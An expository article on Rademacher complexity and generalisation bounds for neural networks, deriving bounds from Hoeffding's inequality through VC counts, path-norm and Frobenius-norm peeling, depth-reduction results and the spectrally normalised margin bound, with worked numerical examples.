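# Rademacher complexity and generalisation bounds for condensed neural networks

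## What does Rademacher complexity measure, and what does it guarantee?

Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. It is used mainly in generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights. Many generalisation bounds grow with the number or magnitude of the weights, and for large networks they are often too large to be useful. But a network's nominal size may be the wrong measure. During training, the neurons in a layer can align into a few groups with similar outputs, which is called condensation, so that a wide network computes a function that a narrow one could. Whether condensation gives a tighter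 bound depends on what the bound measures and on what must be fixed before seeing the data.

### Why one function is easy and a trained one is not

Suppose that examples $(x, y)$ come independently from some unknown probability distribution. The input $x$ might be an image, with label $y = +1$ for a cat and $-1$ for anything else. A sample is a set of $n$ such examples. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number, here between 0 and 1, on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss of a function $f$ is its average loss on the sample, and the population risk is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution:

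$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x), y).$$

The generalisation gap is $L(f) - \hat L(f)$. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the distribution.

The gap between training loss and population risk is easy to bound for a single function chosen before the data arrive. The training loss is then an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from its expectation by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the training loss is within 0.014 of the population risk with probability at least 95%.

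Training uses the data to choose a function, so that function's training loss is a biased estimate of its population risk, and the law of large numbers does not simply apply (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021, *Deep learning*). For example, if the labels are fair coin flips, a function that memorises the sample has zero training error but an error of one half on new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each function separately, but a search for low training loss favours functions whose loss happens to be lower on the sample than on the population.

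The usual way out is to control the gap for every function that the search could have returned. Call this set the function class $\mathcal{F}$, and fix it before seeing the data. Uniform convergence means that training loss is close to population risk for all of $\mathcal{F}$ simultaneously, and then it no longer matters how training made its choice. For a finite class the argument takes one more line. The lecture notes *Generalization*, from a 2024 course on the theory of neural networks, add up Hoeffding's failure probabilities over the class and find that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

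$$|L(f) - \hat L(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidate functions and 10,000 examples, this comes to 0.030, only about twice the figure for a single function. The bound grows slowly with the number of functions because that number enters through a logarithm. But the bound has to cover the worst function in the class, even if training would never return it.

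### Fitting random signs

A network with adjustable real-valued weights gives an infinite class, and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is then useless. Rademacher complexity takes its place. Attach to each example $z_i$ in the sample a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and look for the function whose values line up best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of this best alignment over all draws of the signs:

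$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big( \sigma_1 f(z_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(z_n) \big) \Big].$$

"Sup" is the largest value over the class, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. Averaging over samples as well gives the expected complexity, $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F})$.

The threshold functions on the line form a class small enough to work out by hand. Each function equals $-1$ to the left of some cut-off and $+1$ from there on. On two points, these functions produce only three patterns of values: $(+1,+1)$, $(-1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The four possible draws of the signs are equally likely, and the alignments are as follows.

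| Signs | Pattern (+1, +1) | Pattern (−1, +1) | Pattern (−1, −1) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −, − | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 3/4, which is the complexity of the class on these points. On three points the class produces four of the eight possible patterns. Four of the eight sign draws match one of these patterns exactly, and the other four have a best alignment of 1/3, so the complexity falls to 2/3. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because that function's alignment averages to zero over the sign draws. A class that can produce every pattern has complexity 1, however many points there are.

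For functions with values $\pm 1$, Rademacher complexity translates directly into training error on random labels. A function with alignment $c$ disagrees with the random signs on a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of the points, so a complexity of 2/3 means that the best threshold gets one in six random labels wrong, on average. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, similarly describe the complexity as the average performance of the class on random data.

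Definitions vary a little. Some authors put an absolute value around the sum to bound the gap in both directions, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains in a footnote. The absolute value makes no difference if the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. Others use $2/n$ where the formula above has $1/n$, so the constants in equivalent published bounds can differ by factors of two.

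### The theorem and its proof

Write $\ell \circ \mathcal{F}$ for the class of losses, that is, the functions $(x,y) \mapsto \ell(f(x),y)$ for $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, and let all losses lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le 2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\ell \circ \mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

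Bounds of this kind owe much to two papers. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, proved a bound for neural networks and other classifiers that combine many simple ones. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved a bound for general losses and gave rules for working out the complexity of a class from the complexities of its parts. They credit earlier work on the idea, including Koltchinskii's.

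With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term, which sets the confidence level, is 0.041. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to one in a million only raises it to 0.081. This term therefore rarely makes the bound loose, and how tight the bound is depends almost entirely on the complexity.

The short proof shows where the random signs come from. It bounds the largest gap in the class, $\Phi = \sup_f\,(L(f) - \hat L(f))$.

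1. Imagine a second sample of $n$ fresh examples $z'_i$ from the same distribution. The population risk of any $f$ is its expected average loss on this second sample, so $L(f)$ can give way to something computed from data. Taking the supremum after drawing the second sample, instead of before, can only make the result larger. Hence the expected value of $\Phi$ is at most the expected value of $\sup_g \frac1n\sum_i \left(g(z'_i) - g(z_i)\right)$, where $g$ runs over the loss class.

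2. The examples $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average. Swapping flips the sign of the $i$-th difference. One may therefore multiply each difference by a random sign $\sigma_i$ without changing the expectation. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives two copies of the expected complexity, as Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, show in detail. This is the source of the factor 2.

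3. What remains is to pass from expectations to the sample at hand. Replacing one example changes the training loss of every function by at most $1/n$, and so changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables with this kind of stability, keeps $\Phi$ within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its expectation, except with probability $\delta/2$. The same inequality lets the empirical complexity stand in for the expected one, at the same price. Since the complexity enters twice, the total is three such terms.

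Bartlett and colleagues also give a lower bound. If the complexity is defined with the absolute value, the expected largest gap in the class, in either direction, is at least half the complexity minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. So when the complexity is well above $1/\sqrt n$, it determines the largest gap in the class to within a factor of about four. It does not determine the gap of the function that training returns, which can be far smaller.

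If the definition includes the absolute value, the complexity of the loss class cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ when even one function's loss varies from example to example, so a bound of this form cannot either. Without the absolute value, the same limits hold when two functions have losses that differ on some fixed share of examples. When some function in the class predicts perfectly, finer arguments replace the complexity by roughly its square, which can bring the rate down to about $1/n$.

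Bartlett and Mendelson show that one can, in principle, estimate the complexity from one sample and one draw of the random signs, with an error that is very unlikely to exceed a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$. But this requires finding the function in the class that best fits the signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for any interesting class, so in practice people derive an upper bound instead.

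### Linear functions

The simplest such derivation is for linear functions $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a weight vector of length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most $R$. Pulling $w$ out of the sum gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|\le B} w \cdot \sum_i \sigma_i x_i = \frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big\| \sum_i \sigma_i x_i \Big\|,$$

because the best $w$ points in the direction of the sum and has the full length $B$. The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. Expanding the square produces the terms $\|x_i\|^2$ and cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$, and the cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. So

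$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} \le \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The signs mostly cancel, as in a random walk, so the sum grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. With $B = 5$ and $R = 1$, the complexity is at most 0.05 for 10,000 examples and at most 0.005 for a million.

The bound does not depend explicitly on the input dimension $d$, which is also the number of weights. A linear function of a hundred million inputs gets the same bound as one of ten inputs if the lengths are the same. This is the basic reason to hope for useful bounds on models with more parameters than data points.

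### From predictions to errors

The theorem uses the complexity of the losses, but the calculation above is for predictions. The contraction lemma relates the two. If changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most $\rho$ times that amount (the loss is "$\rho$-Lipschitz"), the complexity of the loss class is at most $\rho$ times that of $\mathcal{F}$. Suppose all the signs are fixed except one. Averaging over the remaining sign leaves a pair of functions to choose, one for each value of the sign, and the example contributes half the difference between their losses. That difference is at most $\rho$ times the difference between their predictions. Replacing losses with scaled predictions, one example at a time, proves the lemma. If the complexity is defined with an absolute value, the bound has an extra factor of 2.

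The 0–1 loss fails the condition, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction crosses zero. The remedy is a loss with a slope. Let the classifier output a real number whose sign is the predicted label, and define the margin of an example as $y f(x)$, which is positive when the label is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. For a chosen $\gamma > 0$, the margin loss (or ramp loss) is 1 when the margin is zero or less, 0 when the margin is $\gamma$ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. Its slope is $1/\gamma$. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on it is also a bound on the error rate. For linear functions, putting the pieces together gives

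$$\text{error rate} \le \text{share of training examples with margin below } \gamma + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Again with $B = 5$, $R = 1$ and 10,000 examples, if every training example has a margin of at least 0.5, the error rate on new data is at most $0.20 + 0.04$, or 24%, with 95% confidence. With a million examples, the bound falls to 2.4%. If the margins only reach 0.1, then with 10,000 examples the middle term alone is 1, so the bound is uninformative. Multiplying the weights by ten doesn't change the bound, because the margins also grow tenfold and the bound depends on $B$ and $\gamma$ only through their ratio.

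Strictly, $\gamma$ must be chosen before seeing the data. Koltchinskii and Panchenko allow it to be chosen afterwards by listing candidate losses in advance and adding $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ to the bound when the $k$-th is used. For the tenth loss on the list and 10,000 examples, this adds only 0.015.

### The older measures, based on counting

Before Rademacher complexity, generalisation bounds were mostly based on counting labellings. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked how many different labellings of $n$ points a class of two-valued functions can produce. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every labelling. It is 1 for the threshold functions, since no threshold gives the labelling $(+1,-1)$, and 3 for straight lines that divide the plane.

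If a class has VC dimension $v$, it produces at most $(en/v)^v$ labellings of $n \ge v$ points, which is polynomial in $n$ rather than exponential. By Massart's lemma, a class of $\pm1$-valued functions that produces $N$ labellings of the sample has Rademacher complexity at most $\sqrt{2\log N / n}$. The threshold functions produce $n+1$ labellings, so their complexity on 10,000 points is at most 0.043. Together, the two bounds show that a class of VC dimension $v$ has complexity at most of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor that a more careful proof removes. For some distributions the complexity is of this order.

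Networks usually output real numbers, and the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions is the pseudo-dimension. It is the largest number of points at which one can set levels, one per point, so that every combination of above and below is achieved by some function in the class. Bartlett and colleagues define it as the VC dimension of the class of indicators of $f(x) \ge t$, as functions of both $x$ and $t$. For networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, the pseudo-dimension grows roughly with the number of parameters.

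Neither the VC dimension nor the pseudo-dimension accounts for scale. Linear functions on $d$ inputs have pseudo-dimension $d$ whether their weight vectors have length up to 5 or up to 0.005, but the Rademacher bound is a thousand times smaller in the second case. Bartlett and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which adding a ripple, $\alpha \sin x$, to the ReLU function raises the VC dimension of a certain class of two-layer networks with one adjustable weight from a small value to infinity, however small $\alpha$ is. Taking the sign of the output turns even a tiny ripple into a label that flips, at a rate set by the single weight.

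Counting patterns also doesn't take the data into account, because the count is for the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity depends on the sample, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that the resulting bounds are never much worse than the VC ones. It can be small because the class produces few patterns, which the older measures also capture, or because its functions are small in scale, and a bound may use either fact.

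### When a bound is vacuous

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. Such a bound is called vacuous. (On a task with two equally common labels a bound of 0.6 is hardly better, since guessing achieves 0.5, but it is not vacuous in the strict sense.)

The bound is trivial for any class that can fit every labelling of the sample. Such a class has complexity 1. The 0–1 loss equals $(1 - y f(x))/2$, which halves the complexity, and the theorem doubles it again, so the bound on the gap is already 1 before the confidence term is added. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), deep networks probably have a complexity close to 1 under the 0–1 loss, which would make their bound trivial too.

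A vacuous bound is not evidence that a network generalises badly, because the bound must hold for every function in the class. That class can contain both the memorising function described at the start and an excellent image classifier. Within this framework, the only remedy is a smaller class, which must be chosen before seeing the data and must still contain the function that training returns. On some learning problems, a method predicts well but uniform convergence gives a poor bound for every such class.

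## How do bounds for neural networks depend on weight norms and parameter counts?

The bound for linear functions depends on the length of the weight vector, not on the number of weights. Some bounds for neural networks depend on the number of parameters but not on their magnitudes, while others depend on a norm of the weights and may not depend on the number of parameters.

The simplest case is a two-layer ReLU network, which has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single output:

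$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,[w_j \cdot x]_+ ,\qquad [z]_+ = \max(z, 0).$$

Neuron $j$ has an input weight vector $w_j$ with $d$ entries and an output weight $a_j$. Networks usually also have biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums. The derivations below omit them because a hidden-layer bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1.

### Counting parameters

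We take the sign of $f(x)$ as the predicted label and count the labellings of $n$ inputs that the network can produce. A neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive, so it classifies the inputs with a plane through the origin. Such classifiers have VC dimension $d$, so each neuron has at most $(en/d)^d$ on–off patterns on the sample, and the whole layer has at most $(en/d)^{md}$.

Now fix one of these patterns. Each neuron that is on contributes $a_j w_j \cdot x_i$ to the output, and the others contribute nothing, so the output is linear in the $md$ entries of the vectors $a_j w_j$. This allows at most $(en/md)^{md}$ labellings when $n \ge md$. Multiplying the two counts gives at most $(en/d)^{2md}$ labellings in total, and by Massart's lemma

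$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le 2\sqrt{\frac{md\,\log(en/d)}{n}}.$$

For the 0–1 loss, the bound on the generalisation gap is this number plus the confidence term. With 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and a million examples, the bound is 0.45. With 250 neurons it is just over 1, and therefore vacuous, even though there are about 40 examples per weight. A sharper count would improve the constant but not the growth with $\sqrt{md}$.

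A similar count works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. Once the on–off pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, the next layer's weighted sums are polynomials in the weights, and standard results limit how many sign patterns these polynomials can produce. The best known bound of this type is in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017). For a ReLU network with $p$ weights and biases and depth $D$ (the number of layers of weights), the VC dimension is at most of order $pD\log p$, and for some networks it is at least of order $pD\log(p/D)$. In practice $D$ is far smaller than $p$, so the two bounds agree up to a constant factor.

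The same upper bound holds for the pseudo-dimension, up to constants, because a network with one more input and one more weight can compute $f(x) - t$ for any level $t$, a standard trick that *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) also uses. The resulting gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{pD\log p}{n}},$$

or, at a fixed depth, the square root of the number of parameters times a logarithm, divided by the number of examples.

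The factor $D$ is an average over the parameters. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues show that parameters near the input add more to their upper bound than those near the output, because they affect the on–off patterns of all later layers. For neurons that output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order $p \log p$ at any depth.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the digits of its weights. Each input is a pair $(i, j)$, with $i$ between 1 and $r$ and $j$ between 1 and $s$. The first layer has one weight for each $i$, and the binary digits of that weight are the desired labels of $(i,1), (i,2), \dots, (i,s)$. The later layers extract digit $j$. In the simplest version, a number of weights proportional to $r+s$ is enough to produce every labelling of the $rs$ points. But the later layers must magnify differences as small as $2^{-s}$ by a factor of around $2^s$ to change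 the output, and so the label, by a fixed amount. This requires large weights or many layers. Limiting the size of the weights rules out much of this behaviour.

### The path norm of a two-layer network

The path norm of a two-layer network is $\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, where $a_j$ is the output weight of neuron $j$ and $\|w_j\|$ is the length of its input weight vector. The class considered here contains all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, with path norm at most $\Lambda$, on inputs of length at most $R$.

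ReLU is homogeneous, which means that $[cz]_+ = c\,[z]_+$ for every $c \ge 0$. One can therefore pull the length of each $w_j$ out of its neuron and leave a unit vector $u_j = w_j/\|w_j\|$. The alignment with the random signs becomes

$$\sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i) = \sum_j a_j\|w_j\| \Big( \sum_i \sigma_i\,[u_j \cdot x_i]_+ \Big).$$

The coefficients $a_j\|w_j\|$ have absolute values that sum to at most $\Lambda$. A weighted sum of this kind can't exceed $\Lambda$ times its largest term, so

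$$\sup_f \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i) = \Lambda \sup_{\|u\| = 1} \Big| \sum_i \sigma_i\,[u \cdot x_i]_+ \Big| .$$

The two sides are equal because a single neuron reaches the maximum. It points in the best direction $u$, uses the whole allowance $\Lambda$, and has whichever output sign makes the sum positive. Spreading the allowance over more neurons can't increase the sum.

Next, allow $u$ to be any vector of length at most 1, including zero. The largest absolute value is then at most the largest value of the sum plus the largest value of its negative. These have the same average, because reversing all the signs $\sigma_i$ exchanges them. Removing the absolute value therefore costs a factor of 2. The ReLU has slope at most 1, so the contraction lemma removes it at no further cost:

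$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac{2\Lambda}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|u\|\le 1} \sum_i \sigma_i\, u \cdot x_i \le \frac{2\Lambda}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} \le \frac{2\Lambda R}{\sqrt n}.$$

The second inequality follows from the calculation for linear functions with $B = 1$. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) gives the same bound, including the factor of 2.

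The bound does not depend explicitly on the width $m$. With $\Lambda = 5$, $R = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.1, whether the hidden layer has ten neurons or ten million. However, a wider network may well have a larger path norm after training, which would increase the bound.

For this class, the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. Since $t = [t]_+ - [-t]_+$, two neurons with opposite input weights can compute any linear function, and a linear function with a weight vector of length $\Lambda/2$ needs a path norm of $\Lambda$. The class therefore contains all linear functions with weight vectors up to that length, and their complexity is at least $\frac{\Lambda}{2\sqrt2\, n}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$. The upper bound is less than six times this lower bound on every sample. Lei and Xie use the same identity to prove a lower bound that also covers networks whose weight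 norms are measured relative to their starting weights.

For two-layer ReLU networks, weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training loss, amounts to penalising the path norm. For each neuron, $a_j^2 + \|w_j\|^2$ is at least $2|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, with equality when $|a_j| = \|w_j\|$. One can make these norms equal by multiplying $w_j$ by a positive constant and dividing $a_j$ by it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, conclude that the smallest sum of squares with which such a network can represent a function is twice the smallest path norm.

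Many papers use a product of Frobenius norms instead. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $W$ is the matrix with rows $w_j$, the path norm is at most $\|a\|\,\|W\|_F$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. This happens in an example from Lei and Xie, where all output weights equal $1/\sqrt m$ and only one neuron has non-zero input weights. They give the example for distances from the initial weights, but it also works for the weights themselves. The Frobenius product is larger because it includes the output weights of neurons whose input weights are zero.

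### Peeling a deep network

A deep ReLU network with a single output computes

$$f(x) = W_D\,[\,W_{D-1}\,[\cdots[W_1 x]_+\cdots]_+\,]_+ ,$$

where each row of the matrix $W_j$ holds the input weights of one neuron. Suppose that $\|W_j\|_F \le M_j$ for every layer, and write $M$ for the product $M_1 M_2\cdots M_D$. Neyshabur and colleagues bound the complexity of this class by removing one layer at a time, a method known as peeling.

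The output layer is a single row, and its best choice points in the direction of the vector it multiplies. Removing it gives

$$\sup_{W_D} \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i) = M_D\, \Big\| \sum_i \sigma_i\,[W_{D-1}\, g(x_i)]_+ \Big\| ,$$

where $g$ stands for everything below layer $D-1$. The squared length on the right is a sum over the neurons of layer $D-1$. After pulling out the length of each neuron's weight vector, neuron $j$ contributes $\|w_j\|^2$ times a squared alignment that depends only on its direction. The values $\|w_j\|^2$ sum to at most $M_{D-1}^2$. As in the two-layer case, the maximum puts the whole allowance on one neuron, so the width drops out again. Removing the absolute value and the ReLU then costs a factor of 2:

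$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup \Big\| \sum_i \sigma_i\,[W_{D-1}\, g(x_i)]_+ \Big\| \le 2M_{D-1}\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup \Big\| \sum_i \sigma_i\, g(x_i) \Big\| .$$

The right-hand side has the same form with one layer fewer. After $D-1$ rounds only the inputs remain, and

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac{2^{D-1} M R}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor is 2 for two layers, which matches the path-norm bound. It grows to 512 for ten layers and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for fifty, even if every Frobenius norm is 1.

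Neyshabur and colleagues also found which norms give a bound that does not depend on the width. They measure the input weights of each neuron with an $\ell_s$ norm (the $s$-th root of the sum of the $s$-th powers of the absolute values) and combine the results over the neurons of a layer with an $\ell_q$ norm. The bound is independent of the width if $1/s + 1/q \ge 1$. The Frobenius norm, with $s = q = 2$, satisfies this condition with equality.

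Limiting the Euclidean length of each neuron's weight vector separately ($s = 2$, $q = \infty$) does not give a width-independent bound, and with three or more layers no better proof could remove the width. Suppose a neuron is replaced with $m$ identical copies, which the next layer averages with weights $1/m$. The function stays the same, and the largest length in the copies' layer does not increase, but the averaging weights form a vector of length only $1/\sqrt m$. A wide enough network can therefore compute any function that a three-layer network can, with an arbitrarily small product of norms, so limiting that product does not restrict which of these functions can be computed.

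### From exponential to square-root depth

The factor of 2 per layer is hard to avoid in peeling. Neyshabur and colleagues give an example with three data points in which adding a layer raises the complexity by a twelfth, even though all the norms are 1. A layer-by-layer argument that allows for the worst case each time therefore gives a bound that grows exponentially with depth.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the factors of 2 but moved them inside a logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, for any $\lambda > 0$,

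$$n\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac1\lambda \log\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_f \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big).$$

They then peel the layers inside the exponential. Each step still costs at most a factor of 2, but the factor now multiplies the expectation inside the logarithm. With $Z = M\,\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\|$, the result is

$$n\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac1\lambda \log\big( 2^D\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma\, e^{\lambda Z} \big) = \frac{D\log 2}{\lambda} + \frac1\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_\sigma\, e^{\lambda Z}.$$

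Let $s = \sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$. The average of $Z$ is at most $Ms$. Flipping one sign changes $Z$ by at most $2M\|x_i\|$, so $Z$ stays close to its average, and the last term is at most $Ms + \lambda M^2 s^2/2$. A small $\lambda$ makes the depth term large and a large $\lambda$ makes the fluctuation term large. The best compromise is $\lambda = \sqrt{2D\log 2}/(Ms)$, which gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac{MR\,\big(\sqrt{2D\log 2} + 1\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

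The factor for ten layers falls from 512 to 4.7, and for fifty layers it is 9.3. For two layers, the direct calculation gives a slightly smaller factor, 2 instead of 2.7.

A version of the argument that doesn't require a homogeneous activation function covers networks in which the absolute input weights of each neuron in layer $j$ sum to at most $M_j$. If every input coordinate is at most $R_\infty$ in absolute value, the complexity is at most of order $M R_\infty\sqrt{(D + \log d)/n}$. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, add a lower bound for ReLU networks of this kind, again by building a linear function from two neurons. It equals $M/(2\sqrt{2n})$ times the root mean square of the largest input coordinate. If that coordinate is typically near its limit, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant and the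 factor $\sqrt{D + \log d}$.

All these bounds apply to a class of networks with a norm limit set in advance, but training usually imposes no such limit. As with the margin, one can list candidate limits in advance, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use the smallest one that the trained network meets. For a norm above 1, this loosens the bound by at most a factor of 2 and a small extra term.

One such list is enough for a bound that uses the product of the layers' Frobenius norms in a ReLU network, because multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it doesn't change the function. If a bound limits each layer separately, the list can be much longer. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this adds a factor of $\sqrt D$ to one bound based on norms and ranks.

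### Removing the depth altogether

Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on neither width nor depth. It requires a further norm, the spectral norm $\|W\|_\sigma$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector. It equals the largest singular value of $W$, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The ratio of the two is 1 exactly when the matrix has rank one. (The square of the ratio is called the stable rank, and serves as a smooth stand-in for the rank.)

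Suppose that the product of Frobenius norms is at most $M$ and the product of spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. Multiplied over all the layers, the ratios then come to at most $M/\Gamma$. Since no ratio is below 1, some layer among the first $r$ has a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. For large $r$ this is close to 1, so that layer is nearly of rank one. Replacing it with its leading rank-one part changes the output by at most

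$$R\,\Big(\prod_j \|W_j\|_\sigma\Big) \sqrt{\frac{4\log(M/\Gamma)}{r}} .$$

A rank-one layer passes on only one number. The altered network is therefore a network of at most $r$ layers, followed by a function of a single variable with limited slope, and functions of this second kind add little complexity however many layers compute them. The complexity of the first part grows with $\sqrt{r/n}$, while the replacement error shrinks with $1/\sqrt r$. Choosing $r$ to balance them gives a complexity, up to logarithms in $n$ and for a loss with slope at most 1, of order

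$$MR \cdot \min\left\{ \frac{\sqrt{\log(M/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac{D}{n}} \right\}.$$

Halving the depth-free expression takes sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the other expression. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the depth-free expression is smaller only when $D$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which means more than 100 layers for 10,000 examples.

The assumption on the norms is the larger problem. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, then $M$ is at least $2^D$, and the bound is exponential in depth. For $M/\Gamma$ to stay constant as the depth grows, nearly all the layers must be close to rank one. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption quite restrictive in practice, and present the result as evidence that at least some norm conditions make the network's size irrelevant.

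Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, improved the result to a bound that is never worse and has no explicit dependence on depth unless the limits on the spectral and Frobenius norms nearly coincide in almost all of the early layers. For another family of deep network classes, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) obtains an explicit depth dependence of $\sqrt D$ in some cases and $D$ in others, up to logarithms. So the explicit dependence on depth is now mild, and these bounds are large because of the product of norms.

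### The spectral margin bound

A matrix with many sizeable singular values has a large Frobenius norm. For example, the $m \times m$ identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, yet its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt m$, so the product of the norms over $D$ such layers is $m^{D/2}$. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a bound that multiplies together only spectral norms.

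Their bound covers any number of classes. The network outputs one score per class, and the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For ReLU networks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma + \tilde O\left( \frac{\|X\|_F\, C}{\gamma\, n}\,\log m + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \right),$$

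where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, $m$ is the largest layer size (counting the input and output), and

$$C = \Big( \prod_{j=1}^D \|W_j\|_\sigma \Big) \left( \sum_{j=1}^D \left( \frac{\|W_j^\top - V_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|_\sigma} \right)^{2/3} \right)^{3/2}.$$

Four quantities in this formula need explaining:

- $\|X\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the data matrix, whose rows are the inputs. If no input is longer than $R$, then $\|X\|_F/n$ is at most $R/\sqrt n$.
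- The product of spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input.
- The $(2,1)$ norm takes the Euclidean length of each column and adds the lengths up. Because the formula transposes the matrix first, the columns are the rows of $W_j$, and the result is the sum over neurons of the lengths of their input weight vectors.
- The $V_j$ are reference matrices, chosen before seeing the data. Zero is the simple choice. The identity suits residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, and the initial weights give a bound in terms of distance from initialisation.

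Papers differ on the order of the subscripts in the $(2,1)$ norm, and some leave out the transpose. It is worth checking whether a given bound adds up row lengths or column lengths, because the two sums can be very different.

The proof uses covering numbers. A cover at scale $\epsilon$ is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\epsilon$ of one on the list, as measured on the sample. Each layer has its own cover, whose size depends on the $(2,1)$ norm. An error $\epsilon_j$ made in layer $j$ grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. After accounting for this growth, the logarithm of the size of the full cover is a sum of terms $c_j^2/\epsilon_j^2$, subject to a fixed total error $\sum_j \epsilon_j = \epsilon$. Choosing the $\epsilon_j$ to minimise this sum gives $(\sum_j c_j^{2/3})^3/\epsilon^2$, which explains the unusual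 exponents in $C$. A standard integral then converts the covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

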